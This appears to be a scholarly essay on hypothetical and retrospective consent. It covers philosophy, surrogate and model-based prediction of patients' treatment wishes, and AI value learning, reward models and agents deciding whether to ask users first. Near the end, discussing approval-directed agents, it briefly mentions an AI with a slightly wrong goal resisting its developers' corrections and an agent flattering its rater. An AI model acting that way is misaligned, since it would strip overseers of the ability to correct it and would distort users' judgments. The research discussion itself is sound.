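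Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that later approval is not consent. Consent permits something that would otherwise violate a right, so it has to come first. He borrows an example from the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff, in which someone steals your property and you later approve. Your approval does not turn the theft into a loan, and is more like forgiveness. If later approval could count as consent, a right would give little protection, because anyone could violate it and hope the owner approved afterwards. Similarly, Clarke thinks that letting deceived participants withdraw their data afterwards gives them some control, but does not change the fact that they took part in a study they would have refused.

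Later approval might still be evidence that an act was good for someone, but only if the act did not produce the approval. Suppose a couple move abroad with their two-year-old daughter. At twenty she is glad they did, because her friends and her favourite places are there. If they had stayed, she would have been equally glad of that. As with the organiser's forecast, either choice would have been followed by evidence in its favour. Her approval would be stronger evidence if she would have approved of moving whichever country she grew up in. An ordinary emergency patient's approval meets this condition, because she wanted to live before the transfusion as well as after it. When an AI system has changed people's tastes, their approval of the system may not meet it.

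In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and change what they care about most. Her main examples are having a child and becoming a vampire. In the vampire example, a person's friends have all become vampires and recommend it, but the change itself may be what made them like it. Paul argues that people cannot make such choices in the usual way, by imagining what each outcome would be like and how much they would value it. One reply is that they can rely on evidence about how similar people felt afterwards. A woman may learn from this evidence how satisfied she is likely to be as a mother, but not whether she should judge the choice by her current values or by the ones she would have as a mother.

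### Earlier and later selves

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He expects to lose his ideals with age, so he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse even if he begs her, and years later he does ask for her consent. Although she might think that the middle-aged man cannot release her from a promise she made to the young one, the land is his, and he is still alive to say what he wants.

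Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), suggests that a person score each option by taking a weighted average of how much her past, present and future selves value it. In one of his examples, a woman is choosing between training as a police officer and as a conservation officer, and she expects either job to change her values.

Suppose she now values police work at 4 and conservation work at 6. If she joined the police, she would come to value police work at 9, and if she went into conservation, she would come to value conservation work at 8. If we leave out her past selves and give her future self a weight of w and her present self a weight of 1 − w, police work scores 4 + 5w and conservation scores 6 + 2w. Police work wins only if w is above two thirds. She should therefore choose conservation if only her present self counts, or if both selves count equally, which gives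 conservation 7 and police work 6.5. If only her future self counts, she should join the police.

Pettigrew does not think rationality requires everyone to use the same weights. He considers giving a future self more weight if it is closely connected to the present one. Suppose a woman choosing between police work and conservation could take a training course that would brainwash her into valuing police work at 100. Giving her future self a fixed weight of even one tenth would favour taking the course. She could avoid that conclusion by giving less weight to a self so unlike her present one. The method also needs a common scale for comparing how strongly different selves value things, and it is hard to say what would show that her 9 as a police officer represents a stronger value than her 8 in conservation.

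A person choosing her own career may be free to decide how much weight to give each of her possible selves. A guardian who set the weights for her would be deciding which self matters more, and could make either job look like the one she would want. He should ask her if he still can.

### People not yet born

A child who does not yet exist has no past wishes to consult. Some critics of germ-line engineering, which makes genetic changes that descendants can inherit, object that future people have not consented to it. Gunderson thinks this objection is confused because people who do not exist can neither give nor withhold consent now, and their later approval or complaint will come too late to count as consent. He also cites Søren Holm's point that the objection would apply even to helpful changes. It would be absurd to refuse to prevent Tay-Sachs disease, a devastating genetic illness, because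 the child had not agreed.

Gunderson also rejects hypothetical consent for future generations. We can often say what an unconscious adult would want because we know her values or those of the people around her, but we don't know what people several generations from now will value. The philosopher Fritz Allhoff replies that we can presume consent to changes that improve Rawls's primary goods, such as intelligence. Gunderson answers that someone could always have values that lead her to reject such a good. He cites Jürgen Habermas's point that a better memory may be a curse for people who need to forget things.

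Gunderson's argument works against claims that future people consent or refuse, but less well against using their imagined answers as evidence of what would be good for them. We may not know whether they will want better memories, but we can be fairly sure that hardly anyone will want a painful disease. Gunderson would rather ask whether a change helps people to reason and act morally. By that standard, helping someone control violent urges would be good and deadening their empathy would be bad.

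Seana Shiffrin raises a wider worry in a 1999 article on "wrongful life", the legal claim that someone's birth has wronged them. She thinks it is permissible to harm a person who cannot consent in order to save her from something worse, for example by breaking an unconscious woman's arm to pull her out of danger, but not just to give her a benefit she can live without. Shiffrin imagines a rich man who drops gold from a plane for the people of an island. The gold hits one of them and breaks his arm. He may be better off overall and even glad it happened, but he did not agree to the risk, and Shiffrin thinks the rich man owes him an apology and compensation. Parents likewise expose a child to pain and death, and the child would not have missed the benefits of life if she had never been born.

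Shiffrin doubts that hypothetical consent can justify having a child, partly because that consent would not depend on anything about the particular person who has to live the life. The patient's friends can say what *she* would want, but before conception there is nobody to describe. Critics can reply that, for the same reason, parents override nobody's rights when they conceive a child, whereas the islander already had a right not to have an arm broken. Shiffrin can answer that the burdens fall on the child once she exists. She does not conclude that having children is always wrong, and her argument better supports the view that parents owe their children a great deal.

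Parfit's non-identity problem makes imagined consent even less useful. Suppose a government has to choose between conserving natural resources and using them up. Its choice will affect whom people meet and when they have children, so each policy would lead to entirely different people being alive in two centuries. If the government uses up the resources, suppose those people will have harder lives that are still well worth living. Conservation would not have been better for them, because they would never have existed. If asked whether they would have agreed to the government's choice, they would have good reason to say yes. Unlike the couple who moved abroad, whose choice influenced what their daughter would approve of, the government is determining who will exist to judge its decision.

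Parfit thinks using up the resources could still be wrong, because the people who live will be worse off than the people who would have lived instead. This explanation does not depend on anyone's consent. James Woodward replied in 1986 that an act can wrong people without making them worse off. If an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes, the refusal saves his life but still wrongs him. A follower of Scanlon could say that anyone living after the resources have run out can object as a person in that position, whoever she is.

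### Rawls's rule for saving

Rawls asks how much each generation should save for the next. His parties behind the veil of ignorance all belong to the same generation, but they do not know which one. Suppose each generation can save 1 unit, which will be worth 3 to the next. If every generation saves, the first ends up with −1 and each later one with 3 − 1 = 2. If none saves, they all get 0.

Purely self-interested parties would save nothing. Earlier generations have already either saved or not. By saving, the parties would get 2 instead of 3 if those generations saved, and −1 instead of 0 if they didn't. Not saving is therefore the best choice in both cases, whereas in the joining game the best choice depended on what other people would do. Yet nearly every generation would do better if they all saved than if none did.

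In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls solved this by supposing that the parties care about their descendants, much as heads of families do. But he otherwise assumed that the parties were not benevolent towards one another, so this looked like a special exception. He later required them instead to choose a rule that they would want all earlier generations to have followed, a solution Jane English had also proposed. Any generation after the first would then compare 2 with 0 and choose to save.

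The first generation still loses by saving, so if the parties followed maximin, they would compare −1 from saving with 0 from not saving and choose not to save. This would leave every later generation poorer. Rawls therefore does not apply the difference principle between generations, arguing that later people cannot help earlier ones. He reduces the loss by asking poor generations to save less, and he does not require further saving once just institutions are secure.

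Rawls's later solution depends more on a moral idea, that each generation should do what it would want earlier ones to have done, than on a prediction of what anyone would agree to. It also partly avoids the non-identity problem, because the parties know that they exist. If they had to allow for the possibility of never being born, they might prefer a rule that produced a huge population with barely tolerable lives.

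The rule requires little knowledge of later people's tastes. It assumes that they will want just institutions and enough resources to maintain them. Gunderson could object that some later people might not want what earlier generations saved, but giving up wealth is much easier than reversing a genetic change made before birth.

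## How accurately relatives and models predict a person's choices

A daughter deciding whether doctors should put her father on a ventilator has to know what he in particular would choose, whereas Rawls's parties can settle on a rule for saving without knowing what later generations will enjoy. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital cannot decide for themselves when an important decision comes up. Somebody then has to predict what they would want, and researchers have tested how accurate those predictions are.

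### Directives, substituted judgment and best interests

People who decide for an incapacitated patient usually work through three standards in order. If the patient has already made the decision, ideally in an advance directive such as a living will, they follow it. Otherwise they use substituted judgment, relying on her values, past choices and statements. If they know too little about her for that, or if she has never been able to make such decisions, they do what is in her best interests, which depends partly on what a reasonable person would want.

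Funer and Hempeler put the directive first because it is better evidence of the patient's wishes than anything a relative could infer, and because a patient who writes one is making a decision as well as revealing a preference. On the second point they quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call directives "performative". But many patients have no directive, and existing ones are often vague or cover some other situation, so relatives often have to fall back on substituted judgment.

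In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes a valid advance refusal binding if it covers the treatment. Any other decision for someone who lacks capacity must be in her best interests. The decision-maker must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her. What she would have chosen is therefore considered as part of her best interests, with no separate stage for substituted judgment. It can carry great weight but does not decide the matter on its own.

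Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities departs further from the usual order. It calls for respect for a person's "rights, will and preferences" and does not mention best interests. In 2014, the committee that monitors the convention said that when serious efforts fail to establish what an adult wants, the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences should replace a judgment about her best interests. The committee also wants states to help disabled adults make their own decisions instead of appointing others to decide for them, though many governments do not accept this reading. Its approach gives weight to what a confused patient wants now, which a relative may overlook by asking only what she would say if her mind were clear. But if a patient is in a coma, interpreting her will means predicting it from her past, as in substituted judgment.

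### How often relatives are right

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies of surrogates, the people who decide on a patient's behalf. Researchers described medical situations to people who could still make decisions, asked which treatments they would want, and separately asked each person's surrogate to predict the answers. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma and on a ventilator for months after a stroke, with little hope of waking, and the question is whether doctors should try to restart his heart if it stops. The review covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers.

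Surrogates correctly predicted patients' choices 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

The studies use imagined situations because nobody can check a prediction against what an unconscious patient wants. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, point out that waiting for the patient to recover would not solve this. She may die, and if she survives, the illness may have changed her mind. But healthy people who say what they would want in a coma are also making predictions, and they may be wrong. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, warn that if people predict their own preferences badly, training or testing a model on those predictions risks circularity.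 The model could score well by reproducing people's mistakes.

Newer reviews have not found much improvement. *Accuracy in Surrogate End‐of‐Life Medical Decision‐Making* (Spalding, 2021) examined 25 studies and found that agreement was generally poor, though the quality of the research was uneven. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) looked at studies that included scenarios about dementia or similar conditions and found a median accuracy of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%.

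Their review also makes the evidence on discussion look less discouraging. In a 1998 study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high if the patient and surrogate had discussed end-of-life care in detail. But a 2009 study of 2,750 pairs found no benefit from such conversations. In an experiment with only 14 pairs, every surrogate who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. Perhaps some mistakes arise because the patient and surrogate picture different conditions, which a general talk about values would not correct.

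### What guessing would score

An accuracy of 68% is modestly better than random guessing, which is right half the time when the choice is between accepting and refusing a treatment. But random guessing is too easy a test, because always predicting the more common choice can be more accurate. If three quarters of people would refuse a treatment, someone who predicts refusal every time will be right in 75% of cases without knowing anything about the individual patients.

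*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* reports a study of 200 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients imagined having a stroke and chose between tPA, a drug that dissolves clots, and various alternatives. Surrogates predicted these choices correctly 76.5% of the time overall, but in the first three scenarios they would have been right more often if they had always predicted the choice most patients made.

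| Choice | Surrogates correct | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| tPA or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| tPA or a clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |

The researchers also calculated kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce given how often each side says yes. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none beyond chance. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 across the four scenarios, so the surrogates seem to have known what people in general would want but very little about how their own relative's wishes differed.

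Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested a similar idea in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). They used American opinion surveys to create a simple rule, which predicts that patients want life-saving treatment only if there is at least a 1% chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. If a scenario gave no figures, the researchers based the prediction on whether the outlook sounded good or bad. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than average.

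Partners also tend to overestimate what they know. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, studied 667 people aged 50 or over in Switzerland. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather well or very well, but the share who answered correctly ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. On three questions about medical treatment, they averaged 1.9 correct answers. Most participants wanted resuscitation (63.3%), would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to regain capacity (94.6%), and would accept reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms (59.1%). Someone who always gave the majority's answer would therefore have averaged about 2.2 out of 3. Part of the difference may be due to people who answered "don't know" instead of guessing.

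### Projecting one's own wishes

People probably mispredict their partner's choices partly because they assume their partner wants what they want. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to imagine an illness that would be fatal without a burdensome treatment. If the treatment failed, the patient would survive but be bedbound or unaware. The researchers lowered the treatment's chance of success from 90% to 10% in steps and noted when each participant stopped accepting it. In random order, participants chose for themselves, chose on their partner's behalf, and predicted what their partner would choose.

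On average, people predicted that their partner would stop accepting treatment at almost the same odds as they would. But when deciding for their partner, they accepted odds about 7 percentage points worse than they would for themselves, and about 5 points worse than they thought their partner would accept. So they did not quite follow the wishes they predicted, and those predictions may also have been wrong. Interviews suggest this is because surrogates want to respect the patient's choice but also feel responsible for keeping him alive and do not want to lose him. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* likewise found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside.

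Batteux and colleagues did not ask the partners what they wanted, so their results cannot show how often projection leads to mistakes. A man whose wife shares most of his views may predict her wishes well from his own. People who had discussed the subject were more likely to feel that they knew their partner's wishes, and those who felt this were more confident in their decisions. But neither discussion nor confidence made them more likely to choose what they thought their partner would choose.

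### Preferences that change

A relative may also remember correctly what a patient wanted and still be wrong about what she would want now. The evidence on how often this happens seems to conflict. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found that in 17 of 24 studies, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Preferences against treatment were more stable than preferences for it. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 later studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of them, at least half the patients changed their minds about their treatment, goals or where they wanted to die.

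Much of the difference may come from how the reviewers counted. Murali and colleagues included anyone who changed even once, and some studies asked patients as many as seven times. Suppose that 15% of patients change their answer between one interview and the next, whatever they said before. Then 15% will have changed after two interviews and about 62% will have changed at least once after seven, even though their preferences are equally stable. Murali and colleagues did find more change in studies that asked more often.

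Some preferences are also steadier than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* tracked frail older people after a sudden illness. At least 80% consistently gave the same importance to each of five aims, such as staying comfortable and remaining independent. Only 61% were consistent about extending life, the aim that matters most in decisions about ventilators and resuscitation.

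Patients in Murali and colleagues' review tended to change their minds when their health, mood or understanding of their prognosis changed. A change that follows better information seems worth respecting, but it is less clear whether to respect one that comes with depression. A relative who imagines the patient's answer has to decide whether to imagine her depressed. These changes also limit how accurately anyone can predict a patient's choices. If people give the same answer twice only 80% of the time, a surrogate who matches 68% of their answers is doing better than it appears.

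### Preference predictors

If predictions based on what most people want can be as accurate as a relative's, predictions based on what similar people want might be more accurate. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler made a detailed proposal for a "patient preference predictor" of this kind. Researchers would survey a large number of people about their treatment preferences and about characteristics such as age, religion and education. A statistical model would then estimate the probability that a patient with given characteristics would want a given treatment. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler thought hospitals could use the estimate to inform the discussion, as a weak default that the surrogate may reject, or as a strong default that gives way only to compelling evidence that it conflicts with the patient's values.

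Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built and tested the first predictor of this kind to use machine learning. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in the survey that Meier and colleagues also used, and tried to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, a second used information that a hospital would probably have in its records, and a third added more detail about the person's preferences. They repeatedly trained the models on four fifths of the participants and tested them on the remaining fifth. All three models predicted participants' choices more accurately than their partners did, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%.

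Even the best result is therefore wrong for about three people in ten, and it may be only a small improvement on predicting that everyone wanted resuscitation. If the share who did was close to the 63.3% in Meier and colleagues' smaller sample, that prediction would have been right about 63% of the time, and the best model added roughly seven percentage points.

A single accuracy figure also combines two different mistakes. Some people would get a resuscitation they did not want, and others would die although they had wanted doctors to try. Predicting "yes" for everyone makes only the first mistake. A hospital would need to know how often a model makes each one, and whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If predictions made with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, relatives could reasonably rely on those and ignore the ones near 50%. At 70% accuracy overall, using a predictor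 to inform a discussion is much easier to defend than using it as a strong default.

### Models of one particular patient

Earp and colleagues want to model the patient herself instead of comparing her with similar people. Their "personalised patient preference predictor" would be a large language model fine-tuned, or trained further, on her emails, blog posts, medical records and perhaps her answers to specially designed questions. Relatives or doctors could ask it what she would want. They were still working on a prototype in April 2026. Earp and colleagues cite Starke and colleagues' results as an encouraging early step, although that system used different methods and Starke had doubted that a personalised predictor would soon be feasible.

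Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a dilemma for the proposal. The patient's emails and posts either contain evidence of what she would want or they do not.

1. If they do, her relatives would be better off reading it. Suppose she once wrote that she would rather die than live on a machine. Fine-tuning mixes this remark in with everything else she wrote and discards the date, the person she was writing to and any sign that she was joking.
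2. If they do not, the model will answer anyway, by drawing on patterns in the general text it learned from. It might associate ordering Chinese food and watching horror films with refusing life support. Because it writes in her style, her family may take this guess for her own view.

Marchegiani suggests using AI to search the patient's writings instead. The system would show her family the relevant passages word for word, with dates and sources, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment.

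The dilemma is weaker because evidence comes in degrees. A patient may never have mentioned ventilators but have written hundreds of messages about hating dependence, nursing her mother and enjoying small pleasures. No single message would settle what she would choose, but a close friend might form a good idea of it by putting them together, and a model might do the same. The search tool would leave this work to the family, who may be distressed and may project their own wishes on to the passages. But Marchegiani is right that nobody could easily tell whether the model had put the evidence together well or made something up, whereas relatives can check a quotation.

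In reply to doubts about models' reliability, Earp and colleagues point out that people's answers also change with a question's wording. They think a model should be judged by whether it predicts better than relatives do, and that only experiments can settle this. As evidence that models are promising, they cite a study in which models using two-hour interviews predicted people's attitudes with about 85% accuracy. But Peng and colleagues explain that this figure is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, a relative accuracy of 85% would mean matching only 68% of their answers. Marchegiani adds that those models had the interview as input when they answered, which would be hard to arrange with years of emails.

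### Tests of simulated people

More general experiments suggest that personal data may add less than one would expect. Peng and colleagues gave a language model each participant's answers to over 500 questions on topics such as personality, abilities and finances. They compared the model's answers with the participant's on 164 new measures, such as willingness to share a news article. Accuracy was 1 minus the average distance between the two answers, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model answers 6, the score is 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between the model's answers and the participants' answers, which is 1 if the model tracks differences between people perfectly and 0 if it does not track them at all.

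| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The model's accuracy of 75% is only slightly better than the 73% scored by a model with no information about the person, and random answers score 63%. The correlations show that the personal answers helped the model tell people apart, but only a little.

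The relevance of the data seems to matter more than the amount. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found that models predicted personality test answers almost as well from a small set of closely related information as from everything available, and better than from demographic facts alone. A personalised predictor might therefore learn more from a short interview about illness and dependence than from ten years of social media posts. On a different set of 17 tasks, six models had overall accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%, and correlations on individual questions were mostly weak. More capable models existed by late 2026 and might do better.

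The models' mistakes also follow patterns. Peng and colleagues found that simulated people were too similar to one another, relied on stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, had ideological biases and were more rational than real people. Zhang and Ma illustrate the last problem with a scenario about a vaccine. Roughly 45% of people typically refuse it, apparently because they mind harm from acting more than harm from doing nothing. Five of the models produced refusal rates between 0.2% and 9.4%.

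This kind of error would change which standard the doctors apply. Under substituted judgment, they try to choose what the patient would have chosen, with whatever fears and habits she brings to the decision. A model that leaves these out is closer to predicting what she would choose if she were more rational, which is the standard of idealised consent. Doctors who relied on the model might have good reasons to prefer that standard, but they would be applying it without having decided to.

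### Whether a correct guess is enough

Some critics would object to a demographic predictor even if it were very accurate. Suppose a model recommends withholding treatment because 80% of women of a patient's age, education and religion would refuse it, and she would have refused too. If her doctors follow the recommendation, they do what she would have wanted, but for reasons unrelated to her own thinking. These critics hold that respecting her means deciding on the basis of values she held or reasons she would have endorsed.

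This objection cannot apply to all general evidence. When doctors give blood to an unconscious stranger, they rely on the fact that nearly everyone would accept it, and hardly anybody finds that disrespectful. If all that matters is whether the patient would have agreed, whatever her reason, statistics can be good evidence. The objection is stronger on Enoch's view that hypothetical consent matters because it reflects a person's deep commitments. Knowing how many similar women would refuse does not show whether the patient's own refusal would express a deep commitment.

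It is also stronger when people disagree and the doctors could find out more. A demographic model will tend to be wrong about people who depart from their group, such as a devout woman who has privately decided to accept a treatment that most members of her church refuse. She could fairly complain that the doctors treated her as a typical member when her sister could have told them otherwise. Relatives also generalise, but they can know when someone is an exception.

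*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people who imagined losing capacity after a car accident. Of these, 78.9% supported using a predictor and 15.2% opposed it. Supporters hoped that it would make them more likely to get the treatment they wanted, or that it would relieve their families. This support is a reason to offer predictors, but it is not consent from people who opposed them or were never asked.

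Surrogates also tend to support the idea. For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one would support using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. The other five said they decided by the patient's best interests, so a prediction of her wishes would not help them. Some interviewees worried that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities. Many also thought surrogates should decide how to use the tool, whatever the patient would have preferred. Patients who want a predictor so that their own wishes will prevail may therefore have relatives who feel free to ignore it.

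A patient could prevent some of this by using the predictor while she is well. Earp and colleagues mention Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style's suggestion that a model could draft an advance directive for someone to correct and approve. The patient would then have made an actual decision, and her family would not have to wonder whether the model had understood her. She would need to read the draft carefully, since people often accept a form's defaults, and to review it as her health changed.

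## AI systems that act on what a user would approve

AI agents are programs that send emails, edit files or buy things for their users. People use them largely because they do not want to check every step, so an agent has to act on a prediction of what its user would approve. Value learning, in which an AI system uses people's behaviour, judgments or words to infer what they want, is mostly an attempt to make such predictions.

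### Turning choices into scores

Developers often start with people's judgments. They show a judge two replies to the same request, perhaps for help planning a weekend in Lisbon, and ask which is better. From many such choices they train a reward model, a program that gives each reply x a score r(x). The scores predict choices by this formula:

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If two replies have the same score, the judge is equally likely to pick either. If one is a point ahead, she picks it 73% of the time, and if it is two points ahead, she picks it 88% of the time. The developers adjust the scores to make the judges' real choices as probable as possible, then train the assistant to write replies with high scores. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used this method with about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, without writing down what a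 good backflip was. Some later methods skip the separate reward model but keep the formula.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses the more general model behind it, called Boltzmann rationality. This model assumes that the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the choice's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks what she prefers. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. With only two options, the model reduces to the formula above, and r is β times U. The score therefore combines how reliably a judge chooses with how much she cares, so a careless judge who cares a great deal about the difference between two replies can produce the same scores as a careful judge who hardly cares.

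Pooling many judges' choices hides more, including whether the judges disagree with each other. If 70% of them always prefer a and 30% always prefer b, the formula puts a about 0.85 points ahead, the same gap it would give for a single judge who chose a 70% of the time.

Even a perfect record of one judge's choices would omit a lot of relevant information. She may not know that the hotel in her preferred reply closed last year, so her choice can raise the score of a reply that is confidently wrong. If neither reply mentions the night train she would have liked best, her choice provides no information about it, and the reward model has to extrapolate. She also chooses within a minute or so, before anyone has taken the trip and had a chance to regret it. The score therefore predicts which of two replies a judge would pick at first sight, a much narrower question than whether a user would approve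 on reflection.

### Separating values from mistakes

A system might learn what a user would approve of from what the user does. Suppose Nadia always books the cheapest flight, even if it departs at six in the morning and she is exhausted the next day. She may value money more than sleep, or she may value sleep more but forget how bad the early flights are whenever she books. An agent that copies her bookings would serve her well in the first case but repeat her mistake in the second.

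In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that the problem extends beyond forgetfulness. They described a person by what she values and by her "planner", the way she turns values into actions. Her behaviour shows only the combined effect of the two. Nadia's bookings are equally consistent with her pursuing her values perfectly, with her having the opposite values and always picking what she likes least, and with her valuing nothing and booking by habit. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help, because the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler. Inferring values from behaviour therefore requires an assumption about how people go wrong, which cannot be derived from the behaviour itself.

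Later researchers have mostly measured how much that assumption matters. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases along with their values, but still had to assume, for example, that people choose nearly optimally or that we already know what they want in some tasks. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed in 2022 that, in the worst case, a tiny error about how people choose can cause a huge error about what they value, though they found conditions that limit the error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people do about as well as their limited time and attention allow. That assumption allows for Nadia forgetting things, but rules out someone who always picks what she likes least.

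Language models have probably changed the practical problem more than any of this. They learn from text in which people explain what they were trying to do and complain about their mistakes. If Nadia tells a friend that she is never taking the six o'clock flight again, a model can use that remark. The proof still holds, because it applies to inferences from behaviour made without any assumptions about error. The models have in effect learned ordinary assumptions about error from the people who wrote the text, and these may not be true of Nadia.

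### Approval in place of goals

Christiano proposed in 2014 that an AI system could do without goals of its own. In his example, an agent called Arthur works for a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called such systems approval-directed agents.

The main attraction is that Arthur would not resist when the developers try to correct a mistake, because Hugh would presumably give such resistance a terrible rating. By contrast, an agent given a slightly wrong goal may pursue it by stopping the developers from correcting it. Because Hugh's rating is imaginary and comes before the action, Arthur also gains nothing by flattering the real Hugh afterwards. That advantage disappears if the developers train Arthur on ratings the real Hugh gives after seeing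 the results.

"If he considered it at length" is an idealising condition, and it may not be enough. A weak chess player could study a brilliant sacrifice for a week and still think it was a blunder. Christiano's answer was to let Hugh consult assistants like Arthur while he considers, so that his judgment improves as they do. But then the standard depends on what Hugh would approve after taking a lot of machine advice, and the actual Hugh may wonder why that version of him should speak for him.

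A blunter proposal is to instruct a language model to do what a particular person would have wanted after thinking carefully for a while. One version specifies the person as he was before superintelligent AI existed, so that the system cannot change the person whose answer it needs. Critics reply that a model trained only to continue text would not follow this instruction, but would write whatever usually comes after such a sentence, which is probably fiction. The objection is weaker for current models, which companies also train to follow instructions. But a model that tries to follow the instruction can still be wrong about what the person would have wanted, and "carefully for a while" does not specify how long he thinks, what he reads or whom he talks to.

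### The unwritten terms of a task

Nobody can list in advance everything a user would object to. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared this to the problem of incomplete contracts in economics. A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every circumstance, and practically all contracts are incomplete.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't penalise breaking vases. A human worker paid by the box would walk around the vase even if her contract didn't mention vases, because she knows what her employer, and if necessary a court, would say about breaking it. They concluded that AI systems need a similar way to fill gaps in the written reward, by predicting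 how a community would judge an action.

The terms a court would read into a contract are a different standard from Hugh's approval. An employer might be delighted if a worker saved time by dumping rubbish in a neighbour's garden, but no court would read in a term allowing it. The comparison between workers and AI systems is limited, because a worker may lose her job or feel ashamed if she ignores the unwritten terms, whereas developers have to train an AI system to give those terms any weight at all.

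### Whether to ask first

Suppose Nadia's agent finds a non-refundable ticket and estimates that she would approve the purchase with a probability of 0.9. The ticket is worth 20 to her if she approves, and a mistake costs her 300. Buying without asking has an expected value of

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 300 = −12

Asking first interrupts her, which subtracts 2 from the value of the outcome. If she says no, the agent doesn't buy, so asking is worth 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16. The agent should ask, even though she would very probably say yes.

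Now suppose a mistake would subtract only 50 from the value of the outcome, and an interruption would subtract 6 because she is in the middle of an exam. Buying is worth 18 − 5 = 13 and asking is worth 18 − 6 = 12, so the agent should buy.

The gain from a good purchase is the same whether or not the agent asks first, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Asking is better whenever the probability of a mistake multiplied by the loss it would cause is greater than the burden of asking. For buying without asking to be better, the agent would have to be more than 99.3% sure of her approval in the first case and more than 88% sure in the second. If the true probability in the second case is 0.85, buying is worth 9.5 and asking 11, so an agent that slightly overestimates the probability, putting it above 0.88, will buy when it should ask.

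The sum includes only the effects on Nadia's money and time. If the decision is hers, she may object to an unauthorised purchase even though she would have approved it, like the colleague who would gladly have lent his book but minded that nobody asked. We could subtract an amount for this from the value of buying without asking, and in the second case any amount above 1 would make asking better. But this implies that a large enough saving would entitle the agent to ignore her, which is false if she has sovereignty over the purchase. On this view, the sum only helps to choose among things she has already authorised.

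A user could authorise some purchases in advance, such as any ticket under £50, and the agent would then have her actual consent. It would still need to predict what she wants, because many tickets under £50 go to places she doesn't want to visit.

### How agents ask and how users answer

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let individual users control what an agent may do. Twelve of them reduce the work of setting permissions. Six of these let users write rules in ordinary language, five predict the rules from context, such as the user's request, and one predicts them from a few of the user's past decisions. The systems that predict rules rely on hypothetical consent, since the user has not stated the rule the agent follows.

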